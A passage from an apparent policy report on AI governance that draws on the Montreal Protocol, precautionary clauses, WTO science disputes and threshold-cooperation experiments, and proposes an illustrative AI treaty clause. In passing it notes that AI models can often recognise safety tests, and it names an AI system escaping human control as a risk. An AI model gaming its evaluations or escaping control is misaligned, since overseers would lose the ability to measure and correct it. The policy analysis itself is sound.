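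The US government was divided too. Declassified papers in the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024) describe how Interior Secretary Donald Hodel and officials from several departments reopened the scientific question in early 1987 and opposed any cut beyond 20%. In May, President Reagan's Council of Economic Advisers, which had also been sceptical, estimated that a freeze and a 20% cut would prevent 992,900 deaths in the United States, and that a further 30% cut would prevent 78,700 more. It put the benefits of the freeze and 20% cut at about 100 times the costs. In the terms of the earlier inequality, L was so large compared with c that these measures were worth taking even for an official who put p, the chance that the theory was right, at one in fifty.

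The real value of c was also lower than it looked. The State Department expected that without a treaty, the courts would force the US to impose cuts alone, which would hurt American companies while their foreign competitors carried on. The companies had expected this too, and in September 1986 an alliance of about 500 producers and users of CFCs had accepted the idea of international controls.

On 18 June 1987 Reagan wrote in his diary, "Right now I don't have the answers." By 24 June he had approved every position the State Department and the Environmental Protection Agency recommended, including the second cut. Benedick gives most of the credit to Secretary of State George Shultz. The National Security Archive thinks the economists' estimate must also have mattered, but calls the change something of a mystery. Neither account mentions any new atmospheric measurement during those six days.

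### How the limits could change

The *Montreal Protocol* of 16 September 1987 froze each country's CFC use at its 1986 level, then required a 20% cut from July 1993 and a 50% cut from July 1998. Developing countries with low consumption could wait ten years. The April draft had offered two options for the last step, which would either require a majority vote of countries or happen automatically unless two-thirds voted to stop it. The negotiators chose the automatic option and made the cut harder to stop by requiring that the two-thirds also represent two-thirds of the members' consumption. A government that still doubted the science therefore had to persuade others to cancel the cut, whereas under the first option it could simply have withheld its vote.

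The same text contains a procedure for going further:

1. Under Article 6, the parties (the countries that have joined) assess the limits in 1990 and at least every four years after that. At least a year before each assessment, they convene panels of experts.
2. The panels report on the science, the environmental effects, and the technology and economics. There were four panels in the first round and later three, as Albritton and Kuijpers (1999), in *Synthesis of the Reports*, list them. In 1989 the parties set up a working group to combine the four reports and draft changes to the treaty.
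3. The treaty's secretariat sends any proposed adjustment to all parties at least six months before the meeting that will decide on it.
4. At the meeting, the parties try to reach consensus under Article 2(9). If they fail, a two-thirds majority of those present and voting is enough, provided that under the 1987 text it represents at least half of the parties' total consumption. In 1990 they agreed to replace this last condition with a requirement for separate majorities among developing countries and among the rest, as the amendment published by UNEP sets out.
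5. The decision binds all parties, including any that voted against it. It normally takes effect six months after they receive formal notice, and no parliament has to ratify it.

This adjustment procedure works only for chemicals that the Protocol already controls. Adding a new one requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. Governments had accepted in advance that others could outvote them on how much and how fast to cut, but not on which chemicals to regulate. The consumption rule also reassured the largest users, since countries with more than half of total consumption could together block any adjustment.

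### From half to zero

While diplomats in Montreal worked on the final text, scientists were flying a converted spy plane and a DC-8 laboratory over Antarctica. About two weeks after the signing, they announced high chlorine levels and the worst seasonal loss of ozone yet. In March 1988 the Ozone Trends Panel, an international group reviewing all the earlier measurements, concluded that CFCs and halons (related gases containing bromine) were responsible for the hole. It also found that ozone had declined between 1969 and 1986 over North America, Europe, the Soviet Union, China and Japan.

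These findings undermined the models that had made the Protocol possible. The models had predicted neither the hole nor the losses elsewhere, so they were probably underestimating future damage as well. Chlorine over Antarctica had tripled to about two parts per billion without visible effect, but ozone collapsed once chlorine passed that level. By 1988 it stood at three parts per billion and was rising. Holding it there would have made the hole permanent, and a 50% cut in CFC production would still have let chlorine rise, because CFCs last for decades.

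The parties met in London in June 1990, after receiving the first assessments, and adjusted the schedule to require cuts of 50% by 1995 and 85% by 1997, with a complete phase-out by 2000. The new limits took effect on 7 March 1991, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). The parties also created a fund to help developing countries pay for the change. Early in the talks, an Indian diplomat had told Benedick that ozone was a "rich man's problem". In 1992 the parties used the adjustment procedure again to move the phase-out in developed countries forward to 1996.

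Industry also changed its practices. Four months after the Montreal Protocol was signed, several hundred industry representatives attended a trade fair for CFC substitutes in Washington. AT&T began to clean circuit boards with a solvent made from citrus fruit. Industrialised countries stopped producing CFCs almost entirely, and scientists expect the ozone layer to recover within decades.

The shared forecasts of 1987 were narrow findings, but they were enough for a 50% cut. The phase-out came only after scientists had resolved the larger dispute. *Eliminating Chlorofluorocarbons* (2003), a chapter on the period, links the spread of calls for elimination to that resolution. The first agreement made the phase-out faster because governments already had a treaty, a list of chemicals and a way to vote on new limits when the proof arrived.

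### What carries over to AI

CFCs had few producers and available substitutes, and ozone loss could be measured. AI most resembles CFCs in having few producers, since a small number of companies build the most advanced systems and the United States and China hold most of the computing power. But a factory had to make every kilogram of CFC, whereas anyone who obtains a trained AI model can copy it at almost no cost. A limit on the leading companies would do little about copies already in circulation.

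Finding substitutes is harder for AI than it was for CFCs, although CFC substitutes were scarcer in 1987 than people now tend to assume. European companies and governments insisted that alternatives did not exist or cost too much, and Benedick acknowledges that the Protocol's targets were initially beyond the best available technology. Companies developed replacements once they knew that the market for CFCs would shrink. A treaty could create a similar market for AI systems that are narrower or easier to control. However, customers wanted CFCs for cooling and cleaning, so chemists could remove the harm to ozone and keep the use. With AI, the useful ability may also be the dangerous one, as with a model that finds flaws in software. A government that wants the most capable system for military advantage will not accept a weaker one.

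The ozone negotiators could measure both the cause and the damage. For example, the world produced about 160 million kilograms of CFC-113, which counted as 128 million kilograms of CFC-11 because its ozone-depleting potential was 0.8. Each country could add up its CFCs this way and compare the total with its 1986 total. Computing power is a partial equivalent for AI, because inspectors can count chips and estimate how much computation went into a model. But there is no accepted factor for converting computation into danger, and better methods let developers get more ability from the same chips. AI also has no measure of damage comparable to the thickness of the ozone layer. The closest equivalent is safety tests, which models can often recognise.

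AI experts also lack the shared forecast that made the first ozone cut possible. The five ozone models differed by a factor of two, while the worried and sceptical AI forecasters of 2023 differed by a factor of more than 150. Ozone negotiators disagreed about how fast the damage would come, but Benedick (2001) observed in *Science, Policy, and Environment in the 21st Century* that its probable consequences were "strikingly clear". AI experts have no such agreement, so their narrower findings could support rules on testing or disclosure more easily than a cut in production.

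The adjustment procedure would be easier to borrow, since a treaty can provide for binding votes whatever it regulates. But it would have to work faster, because AI can change a great deal in six months, and three years passed between the Ozone Trends Panel's report and the date the phase-out schedule took effect. The voting rule would also need thought, because if votes were counted by computing power, as they once were by CFC consumption, the United States could block every change on its own.

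## Precautionary clauses in trade disputes and environmental treaties

The ozone negotiators had forecasts that agreed to within a factor of two. Governments without such consistent forecasts can acknowledge their uncertainty in the treaty through a precautionary clause. Diplomats have written such clauses for climate change, fishing and genetically modified crops since the early 1990s. Trade tribunals and international courts have since had to decide what a government may or must do when the science is unsettled, and how much evidence it must present first.

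### Four treaty wordings

Most later precautionary clauses derive from Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Under this principle, governments facing threats of "serious or irreversible damage" may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. A government can still argue that a measure costs too much, that the damage would be small or reversible, or that it lacks the means to act, since states apply the principle "according to their capabilities". The declaration is not a treaty, so it does not itself bind governments.

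At the same Rio summit, governments signed the *United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change*, which is binding. In Article 3.3, its drafters kept the threshold of serious or irreversible damage but changed "shall not" to "should not", and added that policies should bring global benefits "at the lowest possible cost". Governments disagreed at the time about how much the climate would warm and what to do about it, and the convention set no binding limits on emissions. Rich countries accepted such limits only in the Kyoto Protocol of 1997. Article 3.3 helped governments that doubted the science to join without conceding it, but it is hard to name an emissions cut that the clause required.

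The *Fish Stocks Agreement* (1995), which covers fish that migrate long distances or straddle the edge of national waters, is much more demanding. Under Article 6, states "shall be more cautious when information is uncertain, unreliable or inadequate", whether or not serious harm is threatened. Governments must set reference points for each stock and decide in advance what they will do if fishing exceeds them. For a new fishery, they must adopt cautious catch limits as soon as possible and keep them until they have enough data to judge whether the fishing is sustainable. The later moratorium on fishing in the high seas of the central Arctic Ocean took a similar approach.

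Negotiators argued over individual words in this article. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin, a reporting service on UN talks, Korea objected to applying the precautionary approach "widely" and suggested "if needed", but "widely" stayed in. The results have been weaker than the text. The UN Food and Agriculture Organization estimates that about a third of the world's assessed marine stocks were overfished in 2017, a larger share than in 1995, although many of those stocks stay within one country's waters and so fall outside the agreement.

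The *Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety* (2000) deals with trade in living modified organisms, such as genetically modified seeds. Countries disputed whether these organisms endanger wildlife or human health. They agreed instead on a procedure that lets each importing country decide for itself:

1. Before the first shipment of an organism meant for release into the environment, the exporter or its government notifies the importing country.
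2. The importing country acknowledges the notice within 90 days and normally decides within 270. Its silence does not count as consent.
3. It must carry out a scientific risk assessment, or make the exporter do so and pay for it.
4. Under Article 10.6, lack of scientific certainty about the extent of possible harm "shall not prevent that Party from taking a decision" to avoid or minimise it.
5. If new scientific information appears, the exporter can request a review and must get a reasoned answer within 90 days.

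Article 11.8 grants the same permission for organisms that people will eat, feed to animals or process. These shipments go through a lighter procedure, in which the producing country posts its approval of the crop on a shared information exchange and importing countries apply their own laws.

| Clause | Who acts | Duty or permission | What the state has to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio Principle 15 | All states | Must not use uncertainty as an excuse for delay (not legally binding) | A threat of serious or irreversible damage, and a cost-effective measure |
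| Climate convention, Article 3.3 | All parties | Should take precautionary measures | The same threat, with attention to cost |
| Fish Stocks Agreement, Article 6 | Coastal and fishing states | Must be more cautious when information is poor | Only that the information is poor |
| Cartagena Protocol, Articles 10.6 and 11.8 | Importing countries | May restrict imports | A potential adverse effect; under 10.6, also a risk assessment |

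The Cartagena negotiators could not agree whether their Protocol or trade law should prevail, so they put both answers in the preamble. According to one recital, the Protocol does not change any country's rights under existing agreements, but according to the next, this does not make the Protocol subordinate to them. Which one prevailed mattered because the existing trade rules were stricter about evidence than the Protocol.

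### The beef hormone dispute

The World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement on food safety and plant and animal health, called the SPS Agreement (for "sanitary and phytosanitary"), binds all WTO members. Under Article 2.2 a member may not maintain a measure without sufficient scientific evidence, and under Article 5.1 it must base each measure on a risk assessment. Article 5.7, the precautionary clause, allows a member to act provisionally on the information it has where "relevant scientific evidence is insufficient", provided that it looks for more and reviews the measure within a reasonable time.

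The European Union (EU) began restricting growth hormones for cattle in 1981 and later banned meat from treated animals (Congressional Research Service, *The U.S.-EU Beef Hormone Dispute*, 2014). The United States and Canada challenged the ban in 1996. The EU argued that precaution had become a general rule of customary international law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty. The United States called it an "approach" rather than a principle, and Canada considered it an emerging principle.

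In January 1998, in EC-Hormones, the WTO Appellate Body, which then heard appeals from WTO panels, said it was "unnecessary, and probably imprudent" to decide whether precaution was a principle of customary international law. It found precaution reflected in Article 5.7 of the SPS Agreement, which covers food safety and animal and plant health, and in each member's right to choose a higher level of protection than international standards provide. But the agreement did not make precaution a justification for breaking its other rules, so precaution could not override the duty to base a measure on a risk assessment. The EU had explicitly declined to rely on Article 5.7, which allows only provisional measures.

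On most other points the judges gave cautious governments leeway. They held that a risk assessment need not quantify the risk or show that it exceeds some minimum, and that another government or an international organisation may carry out the assessment. It may be based on the views of a minority of scientists, if they are "qualified and respected", and may cover the effects of farmers misusing a drug as well as laboratory findings.

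The EU still lost because its evidence was too general. The EU relied on monographs by the International Agency for Research on Cancer, which showed that hormones of these kinds can cause cancer but did not examine the residues in meat from treated cattle. One expert, Dr Lucier, put the risk from the added hormones at between zero and one in a million. The judges gave his estimate little weight because he had not studied such residues.

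There was almost no evidence on MGA, one of the six hormones. The United States and Canada declined to submit any assessment of it, saying that the material they knew of was proprietary. The EU lost on MGA as well, because there was no risk assessment. An importing country can therefore lose a case partly because the exporting side holds the data. AI regulators have the same problem, since they depend on developers for many test results.

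The EU kept its ban anyway. On 26 July 1999 the United States suspended trade concessions worth $116.8 million a year and Canada did the same for C$11.3 million, according to the European Commission's *WT/DS48*. Ten years later the United States and the EU stopped trying to settle the science. In May 2009 the US trade representative's office announced a memorandum under which the EU opened a duty-free quota for beef from cattle raised without the hormones (USTR 2009). The quota began at 20,000 tons a year and would rise to 45,000 in the fourth year, when the United States would suspend its retaliatory duties.

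The memorandum also had an unusual provision that kept the legal question open, because both governments preferred beef sales to a ruling. Either side could ask for a new panel after 18 months, but once the panel's interim report was ready, both governments would instruct the panel not to show it to them. In 2019 they agreed to reserve 35,000 of the 45,000 tonnes for American producers, phased in over seven years, according to the EU diplomatic service's *The European Union and the United States sign an agreement on imports* (EEAS, 2019).

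The beef hormone settlement is a rare example of a lasting agreement between governments that never agreed on the risk. The US trade representative still called hormone-treated beef "perfectly safe to eat" on the day the settlement was announced. The deal gave American producers a market for untreated beef while Europe kept its ban. But agreement took about 20 years, and both sides considered untreated beef safe, which gave them a product to trade.

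### When evidence is insufficient

Japan restricted imports of American apples to keep out fire blight, a bacterial disease of fruit trees. When the United States complained, Japan argued that its evidence was sufficient and, if it was not, that Article 5.7 protected the restrictions. In Japan-Apples (2003), the WTO Appellate Body ruled against Japan and repeated that a provisional measure must meet all four of these conditions: the evidence is insufficient, the measure is based on the information available, the government is seeking more evidence, and the government reviews the measure within a reasonable time.

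Japan failed the first requirement, that scientific evidence be insufficient. It argued that despite extensive research there was "unresolved uncertainty" about how fire blight spreads. The judges answered that uncertainty is not the same as insufficient evidence. Evidence is insufficient if it does not allow an adequate risk assessment, whether qualitative or quantitative. Scientists had studied fire blight for about 200 years and had grown more confident that the risk from mature, healthy-looking apples was negligible, so an assessment was possible even if some questions remained. Japan relaxed its rules in 2005 after losing a second case.

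The ruling still left room for precaution, because the judges accepted that evidence can be insufficient even after a lot of research if that research has not produced reliable results. Prevost (2005) concluded that the rulings confine precaution almost entirely to Article 5.7, but found that article's conditions "rigorous, yet realistic" as a guard against protectionism.

The EC-Biotech dispute tested precaution on a new technology, genetically modified crops. The EU approved none between June 1999 and August 2003, though it never formally adopted a moratorium. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained. According to UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, one American worry was that the EU's example had encouraged developing countries to restrict such products too.

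In 2006 the panel found that the EU had caused undue delay in 24 of the 27 approval procedures it examined, according to the case summary *EC – Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*. It treated the moratorium as a decision about procedure, so the EU did not need a risk assessment for it but did have to finish its procedures on time. The panel also ruled against bans by individual EU countries, because there was enough evidence for a risk assessment and the bans were not based on one. As in 1998, it declined to decide whether precaution was a rule of international law, and it noted that no international court had given an "authoritative decision" on the question, Inside U.S. Trade reported.

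The EU also invoked the Cartagena Protocol. The panel said it did not have to take account of a treaty that did not bind all WTO members, and none of the three complainants had ratified the protocol. Negotiators of an AI treaty would face the same difficulty if the United States stayed out. Their precautionary clause could settle disputes among the treaty's parties, but it might give them no defence against an American trade complaint.

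Neither side appealed the ruling. The WTO's *DS291* (2008) records that the United States asked for permission to retaliate and that the request went to arbitration in February 2008, but the two sides then suspended the proceedings. In 2015 the EU let its members ban growing modified crops for reasons that require no proof of danger, such as land use and farm policy. The ruling therefore changed the EU's stated reasons at least as much as its policy. *Whither Science in WTO Dispute Settlement* (2008) criticised the panel for treating risk as something scientists can simply calculate, an approach it considers unsuitable for new and poorly understood technologies.

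The beef dispute returned to the Appellate Body in 2008 as Continued Suspension. In 2003 the EU had replaced its old ban with a permanent ban on one hormone and provisional bans on five others, and it wanted the sanctions to end. The judges set out a more deferential standard. A panel should ask whether a government's assessment draws on a respectable scientific view, possibly a minority one, and whether the reasoning is coherent, but it should not decide which scientists are right. The judges also accepted that new research can make previously sufficient evidence insufficient without overturning the old conclusions.

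They also criticised the panel for consulting two experts who had helped prepare the international assessments that the EU was disputing. But they could not determine from the panel's findings whether the new ban was lawful, and told the parties to start fresh proceedings, according to The Cattle Site's *WTO Dispute on Hormone-treated Meat*. The beef quota followed seven months later.

### What other international courts require

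Trade tribunals consider precaution when a government has restricted something, while other international courts have more often considered it when a government has allowed something. In those other cases, uncertainty about the risk counts against the government for doing too little.

In Pulp Mills (2010), Argentina complained to the International Court of Justice about a mill that Uruguay had authorised on their shared river. Argentina argued that precaution shifted the burden of proof, so that Uruguay had to show the mill was safe. The court said precaution might help in interpreting the river treaty but did not reverse the burden of proof. It also held that general international law requires an environmental impact assessment when an industrial project may do significant harm across a border. Uruguay had broken its duty to notify Argentina, but Argentina had not proved illegal pollution,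 and the mill stayed open. Later that year the two governments agreed to have scientists from both countries monitor the river, an arrangement they had failed to reach during the permit dispute.

In a 2011 advisory opinion, the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea considered what a state owes when it sponsors a company to mine the deep ocean floor, where little is known about the damage. Mining regulations had already turned Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration into a binding duty. The chamber added that precaution is part of due diligence, the general duty to take reasonable care, even where the regulations do not apply. A sponsoring state must act when the evidence is insufficient but there are "plausible indications of potential risks". The chamber also saw a trend towards making precaution part of customary law.

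The full tribunal applied this thinking to climate change in 2024, at the request of a group of small island states. *Precautionary Principle/Approach and the United Nations Convention* points out that the 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea does not expressly require precaution, but the tribunal found it implicit in the treaty's definition of pollution, which includes substances likely to cause harm as well as those that already do. It held that states must meet a stringent standard of care over greenhouse gases, and that science should inform their measures but need not be certain.

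In its July 2025 opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice treated precaution as a guide to interpreting the climate treaties and as part of the care states must take to prevent significant harm. It did not make precaution a separate rule with fixed consequences.

Advisory opinions are not binding, and the climate opinions are a poor guide when experts are deeply divided, because both courts could rely on assessments by the UN's climate panel, whose main conclusions governments had approved. No court has applied these duties to AI. The seabed opinion is the closest parallel, because it concerns a state that sponsors a private company in an activity whose harm nobody has yet measured. A court that followed it could find that a government failed to take due care if it ignored credible warnings about an AI developer on its territory. The court would first have to extend an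 environmental duty to a different kind of harm.

### Sunstein's objection

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the best-known case against precaution in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003). He argued that the strong form of the principle forbids every option, including inaction, because each carries some risk. A ban on nuclear power may mean more air pollution from coal. Slow approval of medicines protects some patients from side effects but leaves others to die of untreated disease. In his view, the principle seems to give clear guidance only because people notice some dangers and overlook others, usually familiar ones or those that come from leaving things as they are.

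In the earlier inequality, the sceptical state that allowed for being wrong about the risk signed because its expected gain of 2.08 exceeded the cost of 2. If it also allows a 20% chance that the real cost is 10, because delay would hold back new medicines, its average cost rises to 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 10 = 3.6, and it no longer signs.

The usual reply is to restrict the principle to serious or irreversible harm, as the Rio drafters did. Sunstein accepts something like this, and in *Laws of Fear* (2005) defends a narrower principle against catastrophe for cases where nobody can assign probabilities. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner argues in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006) that it is reasonable to choose the option with the least bad worst case when decision-makers have no reliable probabilities, care relatively little about gains above what that option guarantees, and face unacceptable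 possible outcomes under the other options. Gardiner adds that the feared outcomes must be realistic, which excludes merely imagined catastrophes.

Extinction would be irreversible, whereas a government can usually lift a restriction. That is a good argument for erring towards caution on AI, but it does not fully answer Sunstein's objection. Deaths caused by delaying a cure are also irreversible, and a government may fear that falling behind a military rival would be permanent. Gardiner's condition about gains is also hard to meet, because many governments care a great deal about the potential gains from advanced AI. Sceptics would dispute whether loss of control is realistic. Limiting a clause to irreversible harm would therefore narrow the disagreement, but the parties would still need a way to compare the harm they want to avoid with the harm a restriction might cause.

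### A sample clause for AI

The following clause is an illustration, and no government has proposed it. It borrows from the treaties and rulings above.

> 1. A Party may provisionally restrict a class of AI systems where an expert assessment gives plausible indications that those systems could cause catastrophic or irreversible harm, and the evidence is insufficient to assess that risk adequately.
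> 2. The Party shall publish the expert assessment, treat domestic and foreign systems alike, and consider the harm the restriction may cause.
> 3. A developer that wants access to the Party's market shall supply the safety evidence the Party reasonably requests. The Party may refuse access until the developer does so.
> 4. The Party shall seek the missing evidence. The restriction ends after twelve months unless the Party renews it and publishes its reasons.

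Paragraph 1 applies when evidence is insufficient, because Japan-Apples suggests that a trade tribunal might not accept a clause based on uncertainty or expert disagreement. EC-Hormones shows how specific the supporting evidence would have to be. A survey in which the median researcher gives a 5% chance of extinction resembles the cancer monographs in that case, because it concerns AI in general and not the systems being restricted. A stronger body of evidence would show how Bengio and colleagues' three conditions for loss of control (dangerous capabilities, a tendency to use them harmfully, and enough access) could occur together in a particular class of systems. It could rely on a minority of experts, provided they had studied the question.

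Under Article 5.7, a government could, oddly, need more analysis to act on a better-documented danger. Bengio and colleagues found the evidence on loss of control inconclusive, so that risk comes close to meeting the article's test. The evidence on AI and cyberattacks is much better, so a government that wanted to restrict a system for its hacking ability might have to carry out a full risk assessment.

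Paragraph 2 responds to Sunstein by requiring the government to consider both sides, but does not tell it how to weigh them. Paragraph 3 addresses the MGA problem and states who must produce the evidence, since Pulp Mills shows that a court will not shift the burden of proof because of precaution alone. Paragraph 3 could conflict with some newer trade deals. For instance, the United States, Mexico and Canada have agreed not to demand a software company's source code as a condition of market access, though regulators may still ask for it in a specific investigation. The expiry date in paragraph 4 is meant to prevent an open-ended "provisional" ban and the kind of delay that the EC-Biotech panel condemned.

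### Which trade agreement would apply

The SPS Agreement deals with pests, diseases, and contaminants in food, so it would not normally cover AI. A restriction on AI would come under other WTO agreements, depending on its form. Rulings under the SPS Agreement are still the most detailed guide to how trade judges handle disputed science.

| Restriction | Main agreement | What the government would need to show |
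|---|---|---|
| Safety rules for robots, cars or other goods that contain AI | Technical Barriers to Trade | The rule serves a legitimate aim, such as safety, and restricts trade no more than necessary |
| A ban on importing or exporting chips or machines | General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) | The ban is necessary to protect human life or health, or the security exception applies |
| A block on a foreign AI service | General Agreement on Trade in Services | If the government has promised to open that sector, that the block is necessary for health or public order, or that the security exception applies |

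WTO members have never settled whether software delivered over the internet is a good or a service, so an AI model that users download could be classified as either.

Unlike the SPS Agreement, none of these agreements imposes a general duty to carry out a risk assessment. In 2001 the Appellate Body upheld a French ban on asbestos under the GATT. It held that France did not have to quantify the risk and could rely in good faith on a minority of qualified scientists. But the danger of asbestos was well established by then, so nobody knows how a panel would treat a harm that has never happened. The GATT's health exception also requires the restricting government to justify the restriction.

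Governments would probably invoke security rather than precaution. The GATT lets a member take action that "it considers necessary" for its essential security interests in certain circumstances, including an emergency in international relations. The United States maintains that each country judges this for itself, but in 2019 a panel in a dispute between Russia and Ukraine held that panels can check whether an emergency exists. When China complained to the WTO in December 2022 about American export controls on advanced chips, the United States replied that national security was not a matter for the WTO. A government that loses such a case can also avoid a final ruling by appealing, because the Appellate Body has had too few judges to hear appeals since December 2019, after the United States blocked new appointments.

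Trade law matters least for the restriction that worried experts most want, which is for governments to forbid their own companies to train a certain kind of system. Such a ban blocks no import and needs no permission from the WTO. The sample clause would not require any government to impose one because, like the Cartagena Protocol, it only covers what an importing country may do. That works tolerably well for seeds, which a country can stop at its border, but an AI system that escaped human control, or that someone used to make a weapon, could do harm even in countries that had banned it. In the terms of the inequality, a clause of permission places little burden on the states that sign it, but r is small. To reduce the danger much, the states where the developers work would have to accept a duty, like the one in the Fish Stocks Agreement, to be more cautious the less they know.

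## Experiments on cooperation when the danger point is unknown

A precautionary clause records that governments are unsure about a danger, but being unsure does not necessarily make them more willing to cooperate. Economists have studied the question with treaty models and with games played for small sums of money, and their results seem to conflict. Some models suggest that ignorance helps countries agree, but in the games, groups that do not know where the danger begins nearly always fail to avoid it.

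### Agreement behind a veil

In 1985, the economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan coined the term "veil of uncertainty" for an idea that Buchanan and Gordon Tullock had introduced in 1962. People choosing a rule that will last for decades often cannot tell whether it will help or hurt them, so they have a reason to pick one they would accept in any position, and less reason to hold out for a private advantage. For example, two countries that fish the same sea may find it easier to agree on shares if neither knows whose waters the fish will move to. As Oran Young explains in *Political leadership and regime formation* (1991), people behind this veil know who they are but find it hard to predict how an arrangement will affect their interests over time. This differs from the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", a thought experiment in which people do not know their own place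 in society. Young had used the idea of a veil of uncertainty in *The politics of international regime formation* (1989) to help explain why states agree on some cross-border problems and not on others that look similar.

Na and Shin (1998), in *International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty*, modeled the argument with three countries deciding whether to join a pollution treaty. They concluded that talks have a better chance before scientists resolve the uncertainty, because countries are more alike then, and that better scientific information may do harm.

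Finus and Pintassilgo, in a 2010 paper also called *International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty*, restate the model in an easier form. Each unit of pollution that any of three countries cuts is worth 1 to the first country, 2 to the second and 3 to the third. Cutting y units costs a country y²/2. Treaty members choose the cuts that are best for them as a group, and a country outside the treaty chooses what is best for itself. The table compares the results when countries know which benefit each of them gets with the results when they know only that the average is 2.

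| | Benefits known | Benefits unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Each country's gain if all three join | 0, 18 and 36 | 18 expected |
| Its gain if it alone leaves | 10.5, 18 and 22.5 | 18 expected |
| Result | No treaty, total gain 29 | All three join, total gain 54 |

When the three countries know the benefits, the one with the least at stake leaves the treaty, and no treaty between any two of them is stable either. Behind the veil, where they don't know the benefits, each expects a payoff of 18 whether it stays or leaves. All three join only because the model assumes that an indifferent country joins.

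The result also depends on other assumptions. If the country with the most to gain pays 11 units to the country with the least to gain in return for staying, both do better than they would by leaving, and the treaty holds even with full knowledge. Finus and Pintassilgo find that with more than three countries, the treaty still has only three members when the benefits are unknown, compared with two when they are known. With ten or more countries that can pay each other, full knowledge produces the better outcome. Fujita's *The Effects of Learning on the Existence of Stable International Environmental Agreements* also extends the model to more countries and finds no significant difference between negotiating before and after learning the facts.

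### Ten players and a threshold

Economists usually describe climate talks as a prisoners' dilemma, in which each country does better by polluting whatever the others do, though all lose if everyone pollutes. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg argued that fear of a catastrophic threshold can turn the talks into a coordination game, in which each country wants to do its part as long as the others do theirs. In their experiment, uncertainty about how much damage the catastrophe would do did not change this, but uncertainty about where the threshold lay made cooperation collapse.

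Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) then varied the width of that uncertainty in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*. Their participants were 500 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany, who played in groups of ten. Each player had €11 to spend on poker chips for a common pool, and another €20 in reserve to cover losses. A player could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each. Every chip in the pool paid €0.05 to each of the ten players. If the pool fell short of the threshold, each player lost €15.

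Some groups knew that the threshold was 150 chips. Others knew only that it was equally likely to be any value in a range centred on 150, and a computerised spinning wheel picked the number after they had played. Before buying chips, players proposed a target for the group and pledged an amount of their own, but neither was binding. After five practice rounds with changing partners, each group played once for money.

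### When one more chip pays

Suppose that the threshold is 150 and the other nine players contribute 15 chips each, for a total of 135. A player who has put in ten cheap chips and four expensive ones has brought the total to 149. The next chip costs €1, returns €0.05 and prevents a €15 loss, so contributing it leaves the player €14.05 better off. Contributing nothing instead of 15 chips would save €6 but forfeit €15.75. A player is therefore better off contributing if the others do. If the others contribute nothing, one player cannot reach 150 alone and should contribute nothing too, so players need some trust in each other even when they know the threshold.

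Now let the threshold lie anywhere from 100 to 200. Within that range, one more chip lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to the player. With the €0.05 return, the chip brings in €0.20 and costs €1. For the ten players together it is worth €2, so the group would like the player to buy it, but the player would rather not. More generally, if w is the width of the range in chips, an expensive chip pays for its buyer only if

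15/w + 0.05 ≥ 1

which means that w can be at most about 15.8. Barrett and Dannenberg predicted that groups would cooperate below this dividing line and fail above it.

| Threshold | Return on an extra €1 chip | Groups that avoided catastrophe | Average chips in the pool | Players who kept their pledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15.05 if it is the last one needed | 8 of 10 | 150.9 | 98% |
| 145–155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 for certain; the other 6 had a 30–80% chance | 153.5 | 80% |
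| 140–160 | €0.80 | None | 117.4 | 55% |
| 135–165 | €0.55 | None | 112.9 | 46% |
| 100–200 | €0.20 | None for certain; 1 had a 7% chance | 77.2 | 18% |

Widening the range of possible danger points from ten chips to twenty took players from succeeding often to failing every time. They still contributed more than the zero expected from pure self-interest, partly because the first ten chips were so cheap.

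The average proposal rose from 152 chips when players knew the threshold to 166 when the range of possible thresholds was widest. In the widest range, the most common proposal was the fully safe 200. Average pledges also rose slightly, but contributions halved. According to the questionnaires, players facing a wide range made proposals and pledges mainly to get others to contribute. An ambitious joint declaration about an uncertain danger is therefore poor evidence that the governments signing it will act.

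### Later experiments

Barrett and Dannenberg's players knew the odds, as did players in most earlier studies. Dannenberg and colleagues (2015), who point this out in *On the Provision of Public Goods*, tried withholding the probability distribution. Their working paper, *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*, reports that every group succeeded when the threshold was known, and that the damage from uncertainty was particularly severe when players did not know the odds either. Groups did better if members signalled early that they would contribute and share the burden fairly.

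Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, used ten rounds rather than one, which let players see whether others kept their word. Groups of six, mostly students and staff at an Australian university, started with $40 each and stood to lose 90% of whatever they had left if the group's contributions fell short of a threshold. When the threshold was known to be $120, 90% of groups reached it. When it could be anything from $0 to $240, only 30% contributed $120. Some groups got a surprise warning halfway through that narrowed the range. Narrowing it to $84 to $156 hardly helped, with 40% of groups reaching $120. Narrowing it to $108 to $132 raised the figure to 70%, though with ten groups per version the improvement was not statistically significant. Only two of those ten groups contributed the $132 that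 would have made them safe.

The same three researchers, Hurlstone, White and Newell, later ran a larger online experiment with 750 adults whose average age was about 40. *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points* reports that uncertainty had a weaker effect when the target was easy. All groups reached a known threshold of 100 tokens, half of what they had, and 80% still reached 100 when the threshold could be anywhere from 50 to 150. With a harder target of 150 tokens, only 64% reached it even when they knew the threshold, and 28% did when the range was 100 to 200. Warnings that the danger was closer than expected raised contributions, but groups that received them were no more likely to reach 150 than groups that had faced the higher range from the start.

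In their review of earlier experiments, Hurlstone and colleagues note that players contribute more when they know a danger point exists, even if they don't know where it is, than when they only have gradual damage to prevent. Agreeing that there may be a catastrophe can therefore increase effort, even if the increase is too small to prevent one.

### Why both results can be true

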